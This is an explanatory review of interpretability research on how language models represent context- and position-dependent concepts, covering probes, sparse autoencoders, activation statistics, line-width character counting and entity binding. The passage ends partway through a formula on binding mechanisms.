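# Interpreting Concepts That Depend on Position and Context in Language Models

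## Tokens, activations and concepts that depend on context

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Chatbots produce answers by repeatedly drawing the next piece from these probabilities. To make each prediction, the model computes long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent, for example by finding which ones change when a text switches from English to French or a story moves to a new scene. Most of their tools examine one list at a time, which corresponds to a single word at a single stage of the computation. But many properties of a text, such as who is speaking in a transcript or how far along a printed line a word stands, depend on what came before. A small number of recent papers examine how models represent such properties and whether the common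 tools detect them.

### How a model processes a text

A model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the decoder-only transformer, the design behind the GPT models, in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two updates to the vector at every position, one from attention, which combines information from several positions, and one from a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and note that whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The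 value of this sum at one token position and one layer is an activation. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position, so a ten-token sentence yields 320 activations of 4,096 numbers each.

Attention deserves a closer look, since it alone carries information from one token to another. At each position i the model computes three vectors from the current activation: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It compares the query with the keys, turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted sum of the values:

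outputᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ, with aᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives a toy case with the three tokens "refund", "order" and "please". The last position puts 30.9% of its weight on "refund", 44.0% on "order" and 25.1% on itself. The activation at "please" therefore carries information about a refund, which the word alone could never supply. Real layers run many such operations, the attention heads, in parallel.

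The sum stops at position i, which makes the attention causal. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, and the model sets the weight of every later token to zero. This restriction suits text generation, where later tokens do not exist yet.

Later tokens also never change an activation that has already been computed. The starting vector at position i depends on token i alone. Each layer then builds the new vector at i from the vectors at positions 1 to i in the layer below, so no layer can use information from later tokens. A researcher who records the activation at the tenth token gets the same numbers, up to rounding, whether the text ends there or continues for another hundred pages. Text-generation software can therefore store the keys and values of past tokens and reuse them at every step, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains.

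Later words can still change how a model treats a sentence, but only through the activations at later positions. In *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) regard this as a limitation and propose an attention mechanism that keeps updating the keys of earlier tokens as the text goes on. They report better predictions than with standard attention at several model sizes. They also describe a simpler method from earlier work: giving the model the same text twice, so that tokens in the second copy can draw on the whole of the first.

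### Concepts as directions

A concept is any property that a person could name and that an activation may encode: the language of a passage, the grammatical role of a word, the number of items in a list so far. (Many papers call such properties "features", a word better kept for the learned units of a sparse autoencoder, described below.) Most interpretability tools assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes concepts as directions in the space of activations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as a weighted sum:

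x ≈ c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ

Here x is the activation, each wⱼ is a fixed direction, and cⱼ is the degree to which concept j applies to the text. The classic example comes from older vectors for single words. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a result close to the vector for "Paris". The difference between the "Madrid" and "Spain" vectors behaves like a direction for "capital of".

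*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. It is unclear how far the hypothesis holds. A strong version claims that models encode every concept they use as a single direction, but there are counterexamples. For instance, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes up a plane. Shi and colleagues warn that a circle could also arise from several correlated one-dimensional concepts squeezed together, so this case remains open. A weak version claims only that some concepts are directions, and Lee and colleagues object that hardly any result could refute it.

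They ask instead that every claim specify the model, layer, concept and texts used to check it. The choice of texts matters a good deal. One set of word vectors scored 75% on an early test of analogies of the Madrid–Paris type, but under 30% on a larger one. For a concept that depends on context, the texts also have to include the same word in contexts that give the concept different values. Otherwise, a direction for the word can be mistaken for a direction for the concept.

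### Probes, sparse autoencoders and some common measures

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a labelled concept from activations. For a yes-or-no concept, the usual form is logistic regression, p = σ(w · x + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the direction w and the offset b. To probe for sentiment, a researcher collects activations from positive and negative sentences, fits the probe on some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that a linear formula can extract the concept from the activations, but not that the model uses the concept. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties of the input are linearly readable even in networks with random, untrained weights. Low accuracy doesn't rule out that the activations carry the concept, since a nonlinear formula may succeed where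 a linear one fails.

Probes find only what someone thought to label, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them, x ≈ Dz. The columns of D are the directions, and z, the code, lists how strongly each feature is active. For example, an activation might have only two numbers, (5.1, 3.9), and the dictionary three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The code z = (2, 0, 5) gives 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4), which is close to the activation and leaves one feature unused. The code z = (5, 4, 0) also gives (5, 4). When a dictionary has more features than the activation has numbers, several codes often fit the same activation, so training has to favour some over others. It does this with a penalty on total activity, which is lower for the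 first code here (7 against 9), or with a cap on the number of active features, called the sparsity budget. The part of the SAE that computes z receives only x, not the neighbouring activations or the token's position in the text.

Three more terms recur in this literature. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first and third features in the example have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the activations along the first two directions gives a two-dimensional picture of a space with thousands of dimensions. In an intervention,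 a researcher changes an activation or a code while the model runs and observes the effect on its output. Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which subtracting a multiple of a sentiment direction from the activations was enough to make a model write text of the opposite sentiment. Unlike a probe's accuracy, such a result is evidence that the model uses the direction.

### Four kinds of dependence on context

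The value of a context-dependent concept depends on the preceding text or the token's position, so it cannot be determined from the token alone. Position is the simplest case. To place the next line break in a document whose lines all break at a fixed width, a model must keep a running count of the characters in the current line. That count is different when the word "the" appears at the 40th character of a line than when it appears at the 5th.

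Other concepts exist only because a prompt sets them up. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) studies such a concept using an experiment that Park and colleagues devised. The researchers draw a small graph, a set of points with links between some of them, and assign an ordinary word such as "apple" or "car" to each point. They then take a random walk of 500 steps along the links and give the model the resulting list of words. The researchers choose the neighbours of "apple" arbitrarily, so the model cannot have learned them in training and has to infer them from the list. The first few words give little evidence of which points are linked, so the concept becomes definite only as the list goes on.

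Topic, scene and speaker change more slowly than the words in a text. In a chat between a user and an assistant, every token of a turn has the same speaker, and the speaker changes when the next turn begins. A story may stay in one kitchen for two hundred tokens. Lubana and colleagues base much of their argument on this contrast between slowly and quickly changing information.

In all these cases, the preceding text determines the concept's value at each token, at least once there is enough of that text. The preceding text is not enough in garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat". Most readers first take "the old man" as a person and stumble at the second "the", but "the old" means old people and "man" is a verb meaning to crew. Because attention is causal, the activation at "man" cannot reflect the later words that show that it is a verb. It can encode the likelier reading, or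 traces of both, and the correction has to appear at the second "the" or at "boat". So if a researcher labels "man" as a verb and trains a probe on the activation there, the label depends on information that the activation cannot contain. Song and colleagues cite such sentences as a weakness of causal attention, whereas Lubana and colleagues point to studies in which language models parse them correctly.

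### Is one activation enough?

Examining activations one at a time can work even for concepts that depend on context, because attention has already gathered information from earlier text into each activation. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on OthelloGPT, a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello from a list of earlier moves. The state of any square depends on that whole list. Linear probes recovered it from the model's activations with 99% accuracy when they classified pieces as "mine" or "yours", but probes for black and white reached only 62–75%.

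An SAE gets no such hint, and its features are whatever directions reconstruct the activations well under the sparsity budget. Lubana and colleagues argue that SAE training treats each activation as independent of the ones before it, although in their measurements a context of 500 tokens accounts for up to 80% of an activation's variance. Information that is present in an activation may therefore be missing from the SAE's code, or be spread across features that nobody would recognise as one concept. Does a tool that examines each activation separately recover context-dependent concepts, given that the activation already contains the context, or does it also need the order of the tokens?

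## How activations change along a text

Whether a tool must take token order into account depends partly on how much the activations reflect that order. If neighbouring activations were no more alike than activations from two different books, a tool could ignore order without losing information. Lubana and colleagues tested whether the statistics of activations change with position and whether earlier activations account for later ones. They used two openly available models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on samples from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, code and other text.

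A sequence can be strongly correlated with its past and still be stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change with position. Suppose that each number in a sequence is 0.9 times the previous number plus fresh noise. Neighbouring numbers are strongly correlated, but once the sequence has settled down, its average, its spread and the similarity of its neighbours are the same around the 50th number as around the 5,000th. Strong correlation with the past is therefore not evidence of non-stationarity, although Lubana and colleagues present both kinds of result under that heading.

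### Counting the directions in use

To see whether activations change with position, take the activations at the 100th token of many different texts and scale each to length 1. Some directions in the space will carry more of their total squared length than others. The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the average of xxᵀ give the share that falls along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and they add up to 1. The effective dimension is

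d_eff = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )

The squares of four equal eigenvalues of 0.25 add up to 0.25, so the effective dimension is 1 / 0.25 = 4. The eigenvalues (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) also involve four directions, but their squares add up to 0.52, so the effective dimension is about 1.9. It is lower because one direction accounts for 70% of the total.

The sum of squared eigenvalues equals the average squared dot product between two activations drawn at random, so it can be estimated without computing the eigenvalues. Lubana and colleagues average the squared cosine similarity between activations at the same position in every pair of texts, then take the reciprocal, an estimate they call the U-statistic. If every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.1, the average square would be 0.01 and the effective dimension 100. They chose this measure after finding that better-known ones took too long to compute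 or levelled off.

In both models, the effective dimension rises steadily with position. For Gemma, Lubana and colleagues plot values from roughly 90 to 120 on web text, 65 to 80 on simple stories and 50 to 100 on code. They conclude that activations become "denser" along a text, so later ones take more concepts to explain.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the measurement, because the effective dimension describes how varied the activations at one position are across texts, not how many concepts a single activation contains. For example, a model could encode exactly one concept in each activation, with a separate direction for each concept. If texts drew on 5 equally common concepts at the first token and 100 at the 500th, the effective dimension would grow from 5 to 100, even though each activation still contained one concept. An SAE would not need to use more features per token at later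 positions.

The absolute values also deserve caution because the formula does not subtract the mean, so anything that all the activations have in common counts as one very large eigenvalue. If a shared direction takes up 30% of the squared length and the rest spreads evenly over 200 others, the effective dimension is about 11. If the shared part shrinks to 10%, the effective dimension rises to about 71, even though the number of directions is the same. In a second set of plots by Lubana and colleagues, the values for Gemma on web text are between about 4 and 9, less than a tenth of those in the first set. Subtracting the mean in one set but not the other could produce a gap of that size. The finding is the upward trend, and the numbers are not a count of concepts.

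### What the surrogates can rule out

A trend needs a baseline for comparison. Signal-processing researchers often compare a signal with surrogates, which Baptista de Souza, Chanussot and colleagues describe as "stationarized replicas" of it in *An Improved Stationarity Test Based on Surrogates*. For the effective dimension, Lubana and colleagues build the surrogate by shuffling the activations within each text after the model has computed them, so the activation from token 12 may end up at position 400. Each text keeps the same activations, but across texts, every position holds a random mixture of early and late ones.

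The effective dimension of the shuffled data stays nearly constant, as it must. The rise in the unshuffled data must therefore depend on where activations occur in their texts, not on the estimator or the choice of texts. But the shuffle destroys all order at once, so it can't show why position matters. The model may be accumulating content, or it may encode position directly. Documents may also start in similar ways, with titles, licence notices or import statements, and diverge later.

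The second measurement, autocorrelation, compares tokens within a text. Lubana and colleagues take the cosine similarity between the activation at position t and the one at t − w, for lags w of about 5 to 20 tokens. In a stationary sequence, the average similarity would depend only on the lag, so tokens 40 and 50 would be as similar on average as tokens 440 and 450. In both models, the similarities at a given lag differ noticeably between positions, which Lubana and colleagues take as a clear sign of non-stationarity.

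The surrogate for this test replaces each similarity with the average over all pairs at the same lag, rather than shuffling anything. This keeps the typical similarity at every lag and removes all differences between positions. It shows what a perfectly stationary pattern would look like, but not how much variation chance alone would produce in a finite sample. A formal test would generate many surrogates and calculate the proportion with a more extreme statistic than the real data. In the documentation of JuliaDynamics, a collection of software for studying dynamical systems, that proportion is the p-value. It can't be calculated from a single averaged pattern, so the autocorrelation result is a visible difference of unknown statistical strength.

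### How much of an activation lies in its past

Lubana and colleagues report that 500 earlier tokens account for up to 80% of an activation's variance. To calculate this, they subtract the mean activation at the target position and project the result onto the activations of the preceding 500 tokens in the same text. The projection is the weighted sum of those earlier activations that is closest to the target. For example, if the only earlier activations are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the closest weighted sum to (2, 1, 2) is (2, 1, 0). This accounts for 5 of the target's 9 units of squared length, or 56%. The reported figure is the variance of these projections across texts, divided by the variance of the activations.

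The procedure fits the weights to the target activation, so an 80% share means that a weighted sum of earlier activations can express 80% of the variance. Predicting the activation before the model reads the token is harder, because the weights would have to be chosen without the target.

Adding earlier tokens also raises the share even when they are unrelated to the target. In a space of d dimensions, k directions chosen uniformly at random capture on average k/d of any vector's squared length. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 100 random directions capture about 4% and 500 capture about 22%. In Llama, with 4,096 dimensions, 500 capture 12%. Lubana and colleagues fit a curve to their results for each model, 1.31 − 1.58x^(−0.17) and 1.35 − 1.52x^(−0.14), where x is the position in the text. These curves give between 55% and 59% at position 100 and between 71% and 76% at position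 500, much more than random directions would capture, so the number of directions alone does not explain the result.

But earlier activations differ from random directions, because any activation from Gemma, even one from an unrelated text, tends to lie along the directions in which Gemma's activations vary most. 500 activations from unrelated texts would capture half of the variance if it were spread evenly over 1,000 of the 2,304 dimensions, and all of it if it were confined to 500. Gemma's variance is clearly concentrated, since the measured effective dimensions are far below the 2,304 that an even spread over the whole space would give. Repeated tokens add to the problem. Nearly any stretch of 500 tokens contains several commas and several instances of "the", and the activations at two commas probably have a good deal in common whatever the texts are about.

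Lubana and colleagues plot two baselines beside their results, one with random directions and one based on the first token of the text. The random-directions baseline is k/d however concentrated the variance is, so it can't settle this question. A better comparison would replace the 500 preceding activations with 500 from another text of the same kind. The difference between the two shares would measure what this particular context contributes, and could be much smaller than the gap between 80% and 22%.

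### Slow changes and straight paths

Lubana and colleagues also separate slow changes from fast ones. They apply a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different lengths, to the activations of children's stories of up to 100 tokens. The slowest tenth of the frequencies, with waves of 20 tokens or longer, contains about half of the signal, compared with roughly a tenth in a sequence without any order. Part of the excess may be trivial, because a story's average activation is constant within the story and counts as slow unless someone subtracts it first.

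Activations trace a path from one token to the next. The difference between two consecutive activations is a step, and the angle between consecutive steps measures how sharply the path turns, with 0° for a straight line. Straight paths make prediction easy. If the last two activations were (0, 0) and (1, 1), repeating the step gives (2, 2). Temporal straightening is the hypothesis that a system transforms its input so that the path becomes straighter and the future easier to extrapolate. Hénaff and colleagues proposed it in 2019 for human vision, using natural videos. Hosseini and Fedorenko extended it to language models in 2023, reporting that such models learn to straighten the paths of sentences without being explicitly trained to. Xu and colleagues (2025) studied it in brain recordings of people following stories.

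The newer evidence from Lubana and colleagues is mixed. For one conversation with a chat version of Gemma, they measured the tortuosity of the activations' path, or how much it twists. The raw activations scored 24.8. The part that their own method, Temporal Feature Analysis, reconstructs from earlier tokens followed a much straighter path, scoring 2.0. But that part is a weighted average of the past, which changes slowly whatever is being averaged. They also measured the path in a two-dimensional UMAP projection, which distorts distances, so the result does not establish whether the path straightens in the full space, where Hosseini and Fedorenko's claim applies.

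### How long single features persist

These measurements all treat an activation as a whole. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) point out that a correlation between whole activations adds up the contributions of all features, so two texts can show the same correlation for different reasons. They instead measure how long a single feature's signal lasts. They used Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, again on the Pile, and trained two common kinds of SAE for each model, with 16,384 features and a sparsity budget of 20.

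Their measure starts from the projection pⱼ of an activation onto the direction of feature j. When the feature is active, pⱼ is usually higher than its average over all tokens. The persistence Rⱼ(τ) is the fraction of this increase that is left τ tokens later:

Rⱼ(τ) = (average pⱼ, τ tokens after j was active − overall average pⱼ) / (average pⱼ while j is active − overall average pⱼ)

Suppose the projection averages 1 over all tokens and 5 at tokens where the feature is active. If its average 16 tokens later is 2, then Rⱼ(16) = (2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.25. A value of 1 means the signal has not faded, and 0 means it is gone. Luo and colleagues computed Rⱼ for lags of up to 512 tokens, excluding features that were active too rarely to measure.

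They also include the kind of control that the projection results lack. They splice together sentences from different Pile documents, never using the same document twice in a row, and run the models on the spliced text. Each sentence is still grammatical and the positions still run from the first token to the last, but no topic carries over from one sentence to the next. Because the splicing happens before the model processes the text, it removes much less than shuffling the activations afterward.

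In natural documents the median persistence stays clearly above zero even at 512 tokens, while in spliced text it falls to about zero long before that. Luo and colleagues fit curves in which persistence is proportional to τ^(−β), where τ is the number of tokens since the feature was active. The exponent β is about 0.32 for natural documents and between 0.87 and 0.92 for spliced ones. On these curves, doubling the distance leaves 80% of the persistence in natural text and a little over half in spliced text. Between the first and the 64th token, persistence would fall to about 26% of its initial value in natural text, but to 2 or 3% in spliced text. The continuity of natural documents can explain this gap. Grammar and position cannot easily explain it, because both versions contain ordinary sentences at comparable positions.

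A feature can persist without the model storing anything, though. An article about Banach spaces keeps mentioning Banach spaces, and each mention can activate the same feature again. Rⱼ(τ) is equally high in this case and when the model carries the topic forward through sentences that never mention it. It also averages over positions, so it is evidence of dependence on earlier text but does not show whether the activations are stationary.

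It does show how features vary in duration. Some signals vanish within a few tokens while others last for hundreds, and a correlation between whole activations would mix the two. Luo and colleagues use this variation to motivate a dictionary that learns a separate rate of decay for each feature.

Luo and colleagues' second experiment bears more directly on whether a tool needs the order of the tokens. They try to reduce an SAE's reconstruction error at token t by adding the feature values from τ tokens earlier, with one fitted weight per feature. They fit the weights on 200 documents and test them on 100 others. At a lag of one token, the correction removes between 0.6% and 0.9% of the error in Pythia and about 0.4% in Gemma. At a lag of 16, it removes only about 0.02% in Gemma. Using feature values from unrelated text does not reduce the error. Between 76% and 91% of the fitted weights at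 lag one are positive, so the correction usually adds more of a feature that was active one token earlier.

The effect is real but tiny. Gemma's SAEs leave a little over a quarter of the variance unexplained, and 0.4% of that is about a thousandth of the total. This is compatible with the 80% from the projection, because the two experiments measure different things. The projection ignores what an SAE could extract from the current activation and fits 500 new weights for every token. The correction measures what a single earlier token adds to what the SAE already gets from the current activation, and it uses the same weights for every text. It can also only strengthen or weaken each feature along its existing direction, so a richer use of the past might recover more. For reconstruction, at least, most of what the previous token's features could contribute is already available in the current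 activation. This result does not show whether the SAE's code presents that information as a recognisable concept.

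## How models represent position and order

A word's position can be measured in several ways. In a document about metals, "tin" might be the 312th token, end at the 46th character of its line and be the third metal mentioned. Its absolute position, 312, does not depend on what the surrounding words are. Its position within the line depends on where the last line break fell, and its place among the metals depends on which earlier words named metals. Position within a sentence, list or table column similarly depends on where that sentence, list or column began.

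### How position enters the model

The attention formula has no term for order. If two earlier tokens are swapped and nothing marks their positions, the first layer computes the same weighted sum at every later token. Transformers therefore need a way to mark positions. GPT-2 and Meta's OPT models use position vectors learned in training, one for each position, and add each to the vector for the token at that position.

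Rotary encoding, which the Pythia and Llama models use, adds nothing to the activation. Instead, it rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. In two dimensions, a query at angle α and a key at angle β have the dot product |q||k| cos(α − β). After rotations by iθ and jθ, where i and j are the positions of the two tokens, the dot product is

|q||k| cos(α − β + (i − j)θ)

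so only the distance i − j matters. If θ is 10°, the rotation adds 30° between tokens 12 and 15, and also between tokens 112 and 115. Real attention heads rotate many pairs of numbers, at different speeds.

Learned position vectors put absolute position in the activation from the start, but a model with rotary encoding has to compute it. Causal attention makes this possible. For example, a head at position i that attends equally to all the tokens so far gives the first token a weight of 1/i, so the head's output can encode i.

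### Neurons that track absolute position

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for traces of absolute position in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They examined neurons, the individual numbers in the middle of a feed-forward block. In OPT, a neuron is either zero or positive, and it counts as active when it is positive. They recorded activity on encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and code, each 2,048 tokens long, and gave every neuron a score for how much its activity depends on position:

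I = average over positions t of [ fₜ log(fₜ/f) + (1 − fₜ) log((1 − fₜ)/(1 − f)) ]

Here fₜ is how often the neuron is active at position t, and f is how often it is active overall. The score is 0 if position makes no difference. A neuron always active in the first half of a text and never in the second scores 0.69 with natural logarithms. Voita and colleagues kept every neuron above 0.05, a lenient threshold. A neuron active 70% of the time in the first half and 30% in the second would score 0.08 and pass, although the words still determine much of its activity.

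The strongest positional neurons don't raise this doubt, because they switch on and off at the same positions in all three kinds of text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons alternate between active and inactive ranges of positions. Their ranges are shifted relative to one another, and together they cover every position. Alternating neurons are common in models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters but absent from larger ones, whose positional neurons mark broader ranges. Voita and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on exact absolute position. Larger models may instead spread the same information across many neurons, which a score for single neurons would miss. A small model trained without position encoding also developed positional neurons, though not alternating ones.

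*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) cites two other reports of similar structure. A 2024 blog post by Chughtai and Lau describes SAE features for absolute position in a model's first layer, and a 2023 post by Yedidia shows that GPT-2's learned position vectors lie on a helix. Position can therefore account for some of the change in activations along a text, and it could confound any probe. But OPT and GPT-2 add position vectors directly to their activations, so these results may not carry over to models with rotary encoding. More recent work studies positions that a model must work out from the text itself.

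### Counting the characters in a line

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and found that the model usually breaks lines in the right place by the third line of a text. In their main example, lines can be at most 50 characters wide, and the current line ends with "also called", at 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", which takes nine characters with its space. Only eight remain, so the model should start a new line, but a shorter word such as "tin" would fit.

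To see how the model represents the running count of characters, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions capture 95% of the variance among these averages. As the count rises, the averages follow a twisting curve, a kind of manifold, through this six-dimensional space. In the first three dimensions, the curve resembles a helix.

After layer 1, linear regression already explains 98.5% of the variance in the count (R² = 0.985), so a simple linear probe would have predicted the count well without revealing the curve. Similarly, someone who measured only height on a spiral staircase would know how far up a person had climbed, but not that the stairs were curved.

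A curve in six dimensions keeps the vectors for different counts similar in length and neighbouring counts distinguishable. On a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or large counts would require enormous vectors. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. As a side effect of the curve, the cosine similarity between two counts' vectors is high when the counts are close, negative when they are further apart, and positive again when they are further apart still.

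Attention heads in the first two layers build the character count. Five heads in the first layer are enough for an R² of 0.93, and eleven across both layers reach 0.97. These heads attend to the preceding line break at the start of a line, then spread their attention over recent tokens further along. Once the line break is out of its range, one head adds an estimate of about 40 characters (eight tokens of five characters each), then adjusts it based on whether the recent tokens are short or long.

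### Comparing the count with the line width

The model also needs the line width, which it represents at the line-break tokens by counting the characters since the previous break. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads then compare the current character count with this width.

As a simplified example, suppose the count and the width are both angles on a circle and each character corresponds to 2°, so a count of 42 is at 84° and a width of 50 is at 100°. If a head rotates the count by 16° before comparing the two, they line up and their dot product is at its highest. The same rotation lines up a count of 72 with a width of 80, so the head detects that eight characters remain whatever the width. This would not work if the model stored each quantity as a single number, because the product of count and width would keep rising as the line filled up. The arithmetic resembles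 rotary encoding, except that the model learned this rotation and it applies to characters instead of tokens.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the vectors for character count and line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before a boundary head transforms them. Afterwards, the similarity is close to 1 when the width is slightly larger than the count. The head therefore puts more weight on the line break as the line fills up. A single head's output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters left, so the model combines several heads with different offsets to distinguish all the distances that matter.

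Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate the words that fit from those that do not. On real text, this boundary has an AUC of 0.91, meaning it ranks a place where the line should break above one where it should not 91% of the time.

### Changing the count

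Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model relies on the curve by intervening on its activations. Across many texts, they erased the count directions from the activations in one early layer, which made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminum example, a single prompt, they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, in three early layers and at the last two tokens. Changing only the six count directions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

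Gurnee and colleagues also disrupted the count by changing the text. In software patches, the string "@@" marks a place where a character count may need to restart. Some of the counting heads attend to it even in ordinary prose, where it has no meaning. In the aluminum prompt, the model had given a line break a probability of 0.79. Inserting "@@" disrupted this prediction without making the line longer. The researchers tested 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the most likely next token. The few that severely disrupted the prediction were mostly strings common in code, and strings that drew more attention away from the line breaks tended to disrupt it more.

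T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), one of two follow-ups that used openly available models, is an informal replication. It reports linear probes with a best R² of 0.87 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.79 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.36 for GPT-2. In every model tested, the best layer came after the first two, later than in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Larger models did not always predict line breaks better. GPT-2 XL correctly predicted 19.7% of them and the smaller Pythia-410m 63.8%, a gap that T-Tech attributes to training data. Because every line was wrapped at 150 characters, the characters used and the characters remaining always added up to the same number, so the probes could have been tracking either one. The Anthropic study avoided this flaw by varying the width.

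In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether improving the curve improves behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to move its average activation for each count towards an ideal helix, without training it on the correct line breaks. This reduced its average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, while ordinary training on the task reduced it to 4.6. But copying the improved geometry into the original model did not reproduce the gain, so the training must have changed something besides the curve. The experiment links the curve to behaviour but does not show that a cleaner curve is enough to improve it.

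### What a list of features shows and hides

Before they found the curve, Gurnee and colleagues tried probes and interventions. These first attempts failed, partly because the researchers had not yet separated the character count from the line width. They then made progress with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns features across several layers. Ten of its 10 million features track the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider at higher counts.

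For most values of the count, two of these features are active. A weighted sum of their directions gives a point between them, so ten features can approximate all 150 averages, with slight kinks in the curve. Crosscoders of three sizes divided the count into similar ranges. T-Tech also found features in ordinary SAEs for Llama and Gemma that peak at different places along the line. These tools had no access to neighbouring tokens, so a method can find this context-dependent concept without using the order of the tokens.

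The dictionary splits the character count into separate features, though. A small sparsity budget can break up a curve in this way. A feature active from 35 to 55 characters is zero at both 10 and 100, so a researcher looking for the one feature that best matches the count would conclude that the dictionary had missed it. The list of ten features also doesn't show that they belong together or what order they come in. The boundary head's single rotation becomes a table of interactions between count features and width features, with a hundred numbers if there are ten of each. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a "complexity tax".

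The features are also hard to recognise from examples. Gurnee and colleagues at first saw dozens that seemed related to line breaks, and understood them only after plotting their activity against known counts. T-Tech reports that automatically generated descriptions often sound plausible but miss the connection with position. Plotting works for character counts because a program can calculate them, but the method is much harder to use when nobody knows which variable to plot.

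### Which entity came first

Suppose a prompt contains the sentences "Pete loves jam. Ann loves pie." followed by the question of what Ann loves. To answer, the model has to track which food goes with which person. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that it does so with binding identifiers, vectors that mark the members of a pair as belonging together. The activation at "Ann" would be roughly the sum of a vector for Ann and a vector for "second pair", and the activation at "pie" would contain a matching vector for "second pair".

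They tested this on LLaMA-30B with prompts that place two people in the capitals of two countries. They estimated the difference between the identifiers for the first and second pairs by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. If the hypothesis is right, this should make the model give each person the other's city. Accuracy did fall from at least 99% to at most 3%, and swapping the people's identifiers had the same effect. Swapping both the countries' and the people's identifiers restored accuracy to at least 97%, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

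These identifiers do not depend on absolute position. When Feng and Steinhardt adjusted the rotary encoding so that the two people's activations gradually traded places, the answers hardly changed. The identifiers also work across tasks. In prompts with three pairs, identifiers from a task about fruit gave 80% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the capitals task's own identifiers and about a third for guessing. But the model has difficulty distinguishing identifiers that are close together, so lists longer than the two or three pairs in these experiments could cause errors.

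*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) examined lists of up to 20 groups and found that order is only one of three signals models use. In the example with Pete and Ann, the positional mechanism retrieves the food from the second group, because that is where Ann appears. The lexical mechanism retrieves the food bound to the name "Ann". The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the word "pie" itself. A model might need this pointer because, under causal attention, the activation at "Ann" cannot contain "pie", which comes later. The lexical mechanism therefore has nothing to match when the question is "Who loves pie?"

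All three mechanisms give the same answer in normal use, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues constructed prompts that separate them. In the first prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. They copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the first. If the activation carries "second group", the model should answer "jam". If it carries "Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it carries a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie".

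The last result could also mean that the activation already contained the answer. To rule this out, they replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", a word missing from the first. Copying the activation at the original layer did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. The earlier activation therefore held a pointer to the answer rather than the answer itself.

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost completely determines the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounts for only about 20% of the answers of Gemma-2-2B. Many of the remaining answers come from groups near the right one, so the model has a rough idea of the position but not an exact one. The lexical and reflexive signals are sharper and make up for some of this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the combination with a formula for the score of group i:

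scoreᵢ = (bell curve centred on the positional group) + (bonus if i is the lexical group) + (bonus if i is the reflexive group)

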